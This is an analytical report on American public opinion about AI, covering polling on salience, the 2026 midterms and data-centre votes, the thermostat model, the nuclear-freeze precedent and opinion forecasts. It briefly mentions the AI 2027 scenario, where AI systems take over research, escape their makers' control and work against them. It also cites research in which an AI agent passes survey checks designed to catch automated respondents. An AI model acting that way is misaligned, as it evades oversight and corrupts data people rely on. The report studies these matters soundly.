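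Deliberation helps forecasters more by showing which opinions are unsettled than by predicting where they will settle. Over a third of the Korean panel began undecided, and nearly all of them chose a side within weeks once they had to think about it. Americans who say AI is moving too fast may be similarly open to persuasion on a pause or a ban. Their support for safeguards seems firmer, since people who heard arguments against regulation still supported it, and people who became more positive about AI still wanted to know when a machine was involved.

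## Will worry about AI's pace decide votes, and would regulation calm it?

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, but hardly any call it the country's main problem. In the midterm elections of November 2026, AI seems to have decided few votes outside local contests over data centres. The results still made strict AI laws more likely, and such laws might reduce demand for more. They would probably calm people less if AI kept growing more powerful.

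### How few people put AI first

Gallup asks people every month to name the most important problem, and counts answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 1% gave an answer in that category in August and September 2026, compared with less than 0.5% in May, June and July. In a sample of about a thousand, one person can make the difference between "less than 0.5%" and "1%", so the rise is too small to matter. The figure had also reached 1% in December 2025 and April 2026 (Gallup, 2026). In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

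An open-ended survey question may miss some concern about AI, because most people name only one problem and someone who fears losing work to AI may answer "jobs". But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the share naming an AI-related problem would be about 2%.

The figure is slightly higher on an easier test. In the poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain describes, 6% put AI among their top two issues. In the same poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded, but believing that AI was likely to cause extinction seems to have made little difference to whether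 people treated it as a voting issue.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, AI's low salience today is weak evidence of how much voters would care after large job losses. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers already worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

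### What the midterms showed

In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI anyway, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

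Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Observers disagree about how much AI affected the result, partly because pollsters measured its importance in very different ways.

| Poll | What respondents answered | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
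| The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | Their top two issues | 6% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The Cygnal figure comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and the NBC figure from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Both can be right, because a voter who has to choose between issues will usually pick the economy, but one who rates each issue separately can call ten of them "major". The NBC question also included data centres, which many voters associate with their electricity bills. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases its headline on exit polling in which a majority called data centres a top issue. The headline goes too far if voters were rating each issue separately, since a majority might have said the same about half a dozen other subjects.

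Questions that force a choice are a better guide to what decides votes. Suppose AI decided 1% of votes, which would otherwise have split evenly, and two-thirds of them went to the candidate who was tougher on AI companies. That candidate's lead would grow by a third of a percentage point, enough to swing only the very closest races. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities just before the election. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

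Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 of those local measures in ten states. Supporters of restrictions on data centres won 46 of them, typically with about 77% of the vote. (Mills gives 40 of 41, from a different count.) In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Support for restrictions averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. Their only loss, in Harwood, North Dakota, was over a rule covering large industrial projects in general.

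Only about 260,000 people voted on these measures, and they weren't typical of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and residents have organised against it. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in its exit polls also opposed data centres in their own community.

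Lundry, a pollster, says the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the issue voters could see. This seems right, so the local results are weak evidence that people want AI itself to slow down. The results could still slow AI development, however. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity.

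The effect of campaign money is harder to judge. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million. Groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million of this, and groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, treats the industry's poor results as part of a wider backlash, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. But Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, including in places where nobody had spent campaign money on AI. Showing that AI hurt the industry's candidates would require comparing them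 with similar Republicans who had no such backing.

Politicians' beliefs about what decided the election may matter more than the actual causes. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. They would have some public encouragement, since the voters who put AI last among the reasons for their vote also placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

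### The dispute over raising salience

Some people who want AI slowed argue that the public already agrees with them, and that their main obstacle is getting it to care more. They see public hostility mainly as a way to slow development, which can work even if Congress never passes a law. A company that expects trouble will spend more on safety, or at least on looking safe. Employees who see something alarming will be more willing to speak out if they expect public support, and a state attorney general looking for a popular cause may open an investigation. On this view, campaigners should talk about jobs and surveillance at least as much as extinction, because those worries are closer to most people's lives.

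Research on business lobbying gives this argument some support. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on technical issues when few voters are watching, because politicians rely on the companies' expertise. This advantage shrinks once the public pays attention.

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that making AI a more prominent political issue is usually a mistake. AI's effects are spread thinly through the economy and are hard to trace, so he predicts that once people are thinking about AI, they will blame it for unemployment whatever the real cause. Politicians will attach AI to causes they already have, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done with corporate power. Support for AI rules will then rise and fall with prices and the general mood of the country, and the rules will be worse as a result.

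Leicht doesn't want to keep every AI issue out of public debate. He thinks large-scale help for displaced workers could never pass without strong public pressure, and advises its supporters to prepare good proposals before that pressure arrives. He worries more about policies that do harm if lawmakers get the details wrong, such as safety rules for the most advanced models. Badly written rules could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders would have less influence over them. He puts international treaties in the same group, and expects a popular movement for a pause to fail.

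The two sides agree more than they seem to. Leicht accepts that public attention is good at blocking policies. His example is the defeat of proposals in Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Musicians in Nashville and people afraid of human extinction could oppose these together without agreeing on anything else. That coalition is now dividing over what to pass. So whether public attention could bring about a slowdown depends a good deal on what the slowdown would require. Local votes against data centres need very little precision, far less than an agreement with China that each side could check.

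The midterms fit Leicht's description of how voters think about AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a webinar Mills reports on that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done. But if Congress passes the kind of legislation Hashim expects, voters' anger about electricity bills will have helped produce fairly precise rules for frontier models, an outcome Leicht thinks salience tends to prevent.

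Leicht's proposal also works only if advocates of regulation are strong enough to bargain without public support. Gage's figures show that they can outspend the industry in elections, but the figures exclude lobbying, where companies may well spend more. Leicht admits it troubles him that his approach delays the public's say, but he argues that elected representatives should first have a chance to work out a policy, which voters can then judge them on.

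His argument can be tested. If he is right, demand for action on AI should follow unemployment and inflation more closely than it follows what AI systems do.

### How new rules could reduce the demand for rules

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a simple account of how people respond to policy. Someone in a cold room asks for more heat, and stops asking once the room is warm enough. Similarly, people who want more of a policy should want less of an increase once the government has supplied some. Wlezien wrote this as

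R = P* − P

where P* is the level of a policy that people want, P is the level they have, and R is their relative preference, meaning how much more of it they want. Pollsters mostly measure R. A person who tells Annenberg that the government has done too little to regulate AI is comparing the present rules with the ones they would like. The answer can therefore change without any change in what they would like.

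As an invented example, suppose AI rules could be scored for strictness, and present rules score 50. The scores people want are spread evenly between 35 and 85, with an average of 60. Everyone who wants more than 50 will say the rules are too weak. Those people cover 35 points of the 50-point range, so they make up 70% of the public. The table shows what could happen next.

| Situation | Average P* | P | Average R | Say rules are too weak |
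|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 60 | 50 | 10 | 70% |
| New law, wishes unchanged | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| New law, but everyone now wants 10 points more | 70 | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| New law, wishes unchanged, but only half the public notices it | 60 | 60 | 5, as people see it | 60% |
| No new law, and everyone wants 10 points more | 70 | 50 | 20 | 90% |

In the second row, demand for stricter rules falls by 20 points although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be, so a newspaper would be wrong to report a loss of interest in AI safety. In the third row, the law has an effect even though it seems to have achieved nothing, because the figure would have been 90% without it.

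P* may rise for AI in particular because rules that seem strict enough for today's models may seem far too loose once companies release much stronger ones. People could then keep wanting stricter rules than the law provides. Answers to the pace question also depend on how the speed people want compares with the speed they see, and companies set the speed they see. A law that required safety tests without slowing development might therefore satisfy people who want regulation but not those who think AI is moving too fast.

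The best evidence for Wlezien's model concerns government spending, especially on defence. In 1980, more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the country spent too little on the military. President Reagan then increased military spending sharply, and by 1984 fewer than a fifth said so. The increase can't explain the whole change, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran had probably raised P* in 1980, and P* would have fallen as those crises receded. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) reports similar responses in Britain and Canada, but less clear ones where several levels of government share responsibility, as they do for AI in the United States.

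Public opinion on issues other than spending has more recently shown signs of the same behaviour. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after Trump had tightened enforcement. Most Germans opposed closing their last nuclear plants when the closure came. However, Europe's moratorium on GM crops did not make Europeans like GM food more, though it may have reduced the number who wanted a ban.

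Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues argued in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021) that the model mainly fits issues on which the parties regularly disagree. On these issues, public opinion tends to move against whichever party is in power, often without people knowing what it has done. Opinion on issues that don't divide the parties doesn't follow this pattern. The parties differ on AI, but less than on most subjects, so a new law might produce only a weak response for now. The response could grow if AI became a standard dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

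Spending is also easier to notice than regulation. Most people have some idea whether the army is growing, but few will know whether a company has tested its latest model properly. A technical law that gets little news coverage would have as little effect as the case in the fourth row of the table, or even less.

An issue may also become less important to voters after a law passes because their attention has faded, not because the law satisfied them. In June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Four months later, after Congress had passed a gun law, the share was 17 points lower. The law may have satisfied some people, or the shooting may have become less vivid. We can't tell which from these figures, because Gallup asked how much the issue mattered, not whether people wanted stricter laws.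 To find out whether an AI law has calmed the public, pollsters should ask separately how strict people want the rules to be, how strict they think the rules are, and how much they care.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a popular demand to halt a technology is the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls soon found around 70% of Americans in favour, about as many as now say AI is moving too fast. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York.

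That autumn, ten states held referendums on the freeze and nine approved it. In California, where the Reagan administration had campaigned against it, it passed by only about 52% to 48%. Support in polls can evidently shrink a lot when people hear the other side and cast a real vote. Support for the freeze also fell to well below half in polls when the question suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up stronger. Americans are similarly hesitant about slowing AI when a question mentions China.

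The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states and 59% of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported it. If about 70% of voters favoured a freeze, as in the polls, then at least 29% of all voters favoured it and still voted for Reagan, presumably because they cared more about the economy or another issue.

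The Soviet Union walked out of nuclear arms talks with the United States in late 1983, and talks resumed in March 1985. Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that November, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. By then the freeze campaign had lost most of its prominence, and its main organisation merged with an older peace group that year. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer argued that the government had weakened the movement by adopting the language and some of the practice of arms control. In Wlezien's terms, policy (P) had risen, so the public's preference for more of it (R) fell.

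The dates only partly fit this. Protests and news coverage were already declining in 1984, before the talks resumed, though Reagan had by then softened his language about the Soviet Union. Fatigue and the defeat in the Senate probably mattered too. Polls that year still found large majorities for a freeze, so public attention seems to have faded well before support for the idea.

Calls to slow AI could lose force, as worry about nuclear missiles did, if Washington and Beijing opened talks, even if the talks achieved little at first. But most Americans never saw a nuclear missile, so they could easily stop thinking about the weapons once rival leaders were shaking hands. They would keep using AI at work and at home during the talks, and they would see from each new model that development had not slowed.

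## What do forecasters expect, and how far can polls be projected?

Forecasters have been publishing predictions about public opinion on AI for about two years, and the outcomes of some are now known. In the largest forecasting exercise, people who follow AI closely expected more public concern than there turned out to be. Another approach is to project poll trends forward, but the poll series are so short that different methods give very different answers.

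### Forecasts that have come due

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran between November 2024 and January 2025. In one question, respondents predicted what share of Americans would name computers or technology, the Gallup category that includes AI, as the country's main problem at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 2%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the actual figure, averaged over several monthly polls, was 0.625%, up from 0.38% a year earlier.

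Two smaller groups came closer. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ten forecasters arrived at 1.24% in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2025). On Manifold, where people bet on events, mostly with play money, prices in *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* implied a median of about 1% and a 34% chance of more than 2%.

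| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from late 2024 | 0.38% | 0.2 points |
| Manifold, median implied by prices | About 1% | 0.4 points |
| Metaculus, ten forecasters | 1.24% | 0.6 points |
| AI Digest survey, median | 2% | 1.4 points |

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than all three. Even the small rise may have been due to chance. In four polls of about a thousand people each, it amounts to roughly 25 people instead of 15.

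The AI Digest respondents were much better at predicting AI itself. They expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to reach 40%, and it reached 40.7%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how quickly progress in AI turns into public worry. AI improved about as fast as they expected and sold far better, yet the share of people who called it the country's main problem rose little.

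Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number without much thought. Some of those who answered more than 5% expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the list. The respondents were also unusual. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who believe this may find it hard to imagine how little others think about AI. However, AI Futures Project's staff, who expect very rapid change, did better than most on this question, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

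The measure may also have missed a real change, because an issue can become much more important to people before many of them name it first. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Manifold's traders had mixed results on two other Gallup questions. In *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup*, they gave a 33% chance that at least 13% of Americans would say in 2026 that AI does more good than harm. The share was 10% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and it fell to 9% in 2026. The traders also gave a 22% chance that the technology category would reach 1% before the end of 2025, which it did in December. One such surprise is weak evidence against them, since events with a 22% chance should happen about one time in five.

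Two predictions about the 2026 midterms are harder to score because they are vaguely worded. Rob Toews predicted in *Forbes* that AI would be one of the central issues, and traders in Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms* put the chance at 63%. The exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor supports his prediction, but the poll in which 1% said AI drove their vote does not. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would take the country by storm and sway some races for Congress or governor. The first part looks right, given how many local measures passed, but it is still unclear whether data centres changed the result of any of those races.

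### Forecasts of a backlash

The most detailed forecast of public reaction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and their makers lose control of them. Its authors called it their best guess, though they stressed that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. It includes three figures that one can check:

- In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, as many fear for their jobs.
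- In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the leading AI company and 60% disapprove.
- In October 2027, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem, after a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest system may be working against it.

No protest of that size seems to have taken place by early December 2026. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a march past AI companies' offices early that year, which the organisers said drew up to 500 people. An ordinary poll question about approval of the leading company would test the second figure, and Gallup's monthly poll will test the third.

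Reaching 20% would require a twentyfold rise in 13 months, since the figure was 1% in September 2026. An alarming enough event could cause such a rise. The share of Americans naming the coronavirus in Gallup's poll rose from almost zero at the start of 2020 to about 45% in April. But the virus was killing people and had closed schools and workplaces, so nobody could miss it. A leaked memo about an AI system would be more like the Hugging Face incident, which many people never heard about, unless AI was also visibly taking jobs by then.

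Metaculus users have expected something similar in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), which covers the share naming AI or technology in January 2028. Their estimate was once 19.3% and later 11.7%. Users who argued for a lower number pointed out that even immigration drew only 14% and inflation 9%. If 11.7% is too high by the same factor as the AI Digest median for 2025 (about 3.2), the result will be a little under 4%. If the factor is instead that of the Metaculus estimate for 2025 (about 2), the result will be about 6%. Both corrections are rough because they rest on one year of errors by small groups or volunteers.

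Prices shown with Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5* imply a 60% chance that AI will rank at least as high as abortion among Gallup's most important problems in 2028. This forecast is less bold than it sounds, because AI may already rank that high. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that only 1% of respondents named abortion in April 2025. Traders also give a 50% chance that AI will be a highly partisan issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

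Forecasters are more confident that opinion will stay negative. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* covers the last suitable YouGov poll of 2026. Net sentiment is the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the reverse. The previous result was −11 points. Traders put the chance of another negative result at about 86%, and thought a figure between −20 and −10 most likely.

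A different argument holds that none of today's polls is much use for forecasting, because most people haven't yet met the kind of AI that worries researchers. They judge AI by chatbots, which answer a question and then stop. An AI that pursued its own goals for weeks would seem more like a person, and therefore more dangerous. A few alarmed people would tell others, and opinion could change within weeks, as it did over the coronavirus. In online discussions since about the end of 2024, people worried about AI risk have made several predictions along these lines:

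- Between 10% and 50% of the public will want AI banned at any cost.
- Republicans will come to favour speed and Democrats safety, which will end the parties' agreement on AI.
- Less probably, no strong backlash will come, because AI will make some goods much cheaper and voters mind unemployment less than rising prices.

Some people in these discussions fear the second outcome most, because they think partisan conflict ended sensible debate about climate change.

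The first prediction covers such a wide range that it would be hard to get wrong. In June 2026, 21% of likely voters already preferred a temporary ban to mandatory safety rules, although the question didn't include the words "at any cost". A proper test would include a specific sacrifice, such as losing useful tools or letting China take the lead. The second prediction is partly right so far. The parties have moved apart on several questions, but most Republicans still say AI is developing too fast. The Hugging Face incident was not a fair test of the argument behind these predictions, because too few people had heard about it.

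Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, make a related forecast about governments. They model two rival states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If a state thinks losing control would be bad enough relative to the gains from winning, pausing serves its own interests better than racing. They argue that the perceived danger is rising, which makes a joint moratorium more plausible.

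The paper cites a 2023 poll in which 43% were concerned about human extinction and a later one in which 64% opposed building superintelligence until it was safe. Because the polls used different questions, each asked once, they can't establish a trend. The paper's model also depends on what governments believe, which may differ from what the public believes.

### Projecting one poll to 2027

Gallup has asked the same question every year since 2023. The share saying AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in both 2024 and 2025, and 39% in 2026. The table shows forecasts for 2027 from four simple methods. The last two columns show how large each method's errors would have been in earlier years, using only the readings available at the time.

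| Method | Forecast for 2027 | Error for 2025 | Error for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the latest reading | 39% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Trend: repeat the latest change | 47% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Trend: straight line through all readings | 34.5% | 9 points | 14 points |
| Return to the average of all readings | 35% | 4.5 points | 5 points |

The two ways of continuing the trend give opposite directions. The latest change was a rise of 8 points, but a line fitted through all four readings falls by 0.3 points a year. Predicting no change and predicting the average worked best in the earlier years, but two tests are too few to show which is better. The average also covers only a short period, and nobody knows whether opinion of AI has a normal level to return to.

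Past changes of −9, 0 and +8 points give a rough range around the "no change" forecast of 39%. The typical change is √((81 + 0 + 64) ÷ 3), or about 7 points. If changes follow a normal distribution with that spread, there is a 95% chance that the 2027 figure will be within 1.96 × 7, or about 14 points, of the forecast, which means between 25% and 53%.

But three changes are too few to measure the spread reliably. The t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples, replaces 1.96 with 3.18, which widens the range to between 17% and 61%. Even an 80% range runs from about 28% to 50%. We therefore can't predict from four yearly readings whether hostility to AI will grow or shrink by 2027.

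Pew's longer series shows how even this calculation can go wrong. Four of its five changes since 2021 were two points or less, but the other, after ChatGPT's release, was 14 points. A range estimated from the years with small changes would have made that jump seem practically impossible.

Projections also depend on which survey question is used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous about them rose to 52%. Continuing both trends would mean more optimism and more anxiety at once. There aren't yet enough comparable yearly results on the pace of AI development to make even this kind of projection.

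### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s to correct overconfident predictions. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the spread of their outcomes, and then adjusts for anything unusual about the new case. A city planning a railway, for example, would look up how much earlier railways had exceeded their budgets and add a similar margin to its own.

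Long-term projections of opinion of AI depend largely on which earlier technology is used for comparison. Each row of the table starts from Gallup's 39% and adds the average yearly change in hostility to one of four such technologies. The social media row uses ratings of the internet industry and assumes that hostility stops growing after six years, because those ratings levelled off after 2021.

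| Reference class | Change used | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1999–2025 | Opposition to new plants fell from 60% to about 41% | 38% | 32% |
| IVF, 1978–2024 | Opposition fell from 27% to 10% | 39% | 35% |
| GM crops in the United States, 2000–2018 | Share seeing serious danger rose from 21% to 39% | 40% | 49% |
| Internet industry, 2015–2021 | Positive ratings fell from 60% to 35% | 43% | 64% |

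The underlying questions differ, so the spread between the figures matters more than any single figure. For 2027 the spread is five points, so the choice of reference class matters less than ordinary ups and downs. By 2036 it is 32 points, which is enough to decide whether most people accept a technology or think it harmful.

The forecast depends as much on the dates chosen for a precedent as on the technology. The nuclear row begins in 1999, when support was low. If it ran from the mid-1970s to 1999 instead, hostility would have grown by nearly 2 points a year, and the forecast for 2036 would be about 58% instead of 32%. A forecaster who already expects people to get used to AI can easily find a precedent and a starting date that support that view. Forecasters are less tempted to do this if they choose the reference class, and state their reasons, before calculating anything. AI resembles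 GM food more than IVF in the conditions that seem to make alarm last, which favours a forecast of slowly growing hostility.

A more basic weakness is that each of these reference classes contains only one technology. A railway planner can check how often costs doubled across many past projects, but the history of one technology doesn't show how much outcomes vary. For a forecast of a year or two, yearly changes across many poll series may be a better class. For example, positive ratings of the internet industry changed by +11, −7, +6 and −14 points in the four years after 2014. Those were turbulent years, and sampling error explains some of the movement, but the comparison suggests that the changes in Gallup's AI series are not unusually large.

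### Why past polls may be a poor guide

AI can change a great deal between one yearly poll and the next. Epoch AI reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Opinion needn't move as fast as the technology, as the forecasters of 2025 discovered. But stable poll results could change suddenly once AI starts doing something people can't ignore, such as replacing their colleagues, and a yearly poll might not show this for months.

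The word "AI" also means different things to respondents from year to year. In 2023 many would have thought of a chatbot, while in 2026 some may think of data centres or of software that does a whole job. Suppose 30% of people think chatbots do more harm than good and 60% think the same of automation at work. If one respondent in ten has automation in mind and the rest have chatbots in mind, the poll will show 33%. If three in ten have automation in mind, it will show 39%, although nobody has changed their mind about chatbots or automation. Keeping the wording constant can't prevent this, but pollsters could measure it by asking respondents what they had in mind.

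AI may also influence what people think of AI. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 60% of Americans had used a chatbot in the past month, while 30% had read a newspaper. Gallup found in June that more than twice as many people had asked an AI for help with AI as had asked another person. If people ask chatbots whether AI is moving too fast, a few companies could influence the answers millions receive, and could change those answers by releasing a new model.

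In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade, which companies may never do about the pace of AI. Bots could also turn people against AI, as Chinese and Russian bots help to do in the United States in the *AI 2027* scenario.

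Automated respondents could also distort the polls. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete online surveys and pass nearly all the checks designed to catch inattentive or automated respondents. Opt-in panels that pay volunteers are the most exposed, so a future change in their results could partly reflect a change in the mix of human and automated respondents. Comparing their results with those of probability panels would help detect this.
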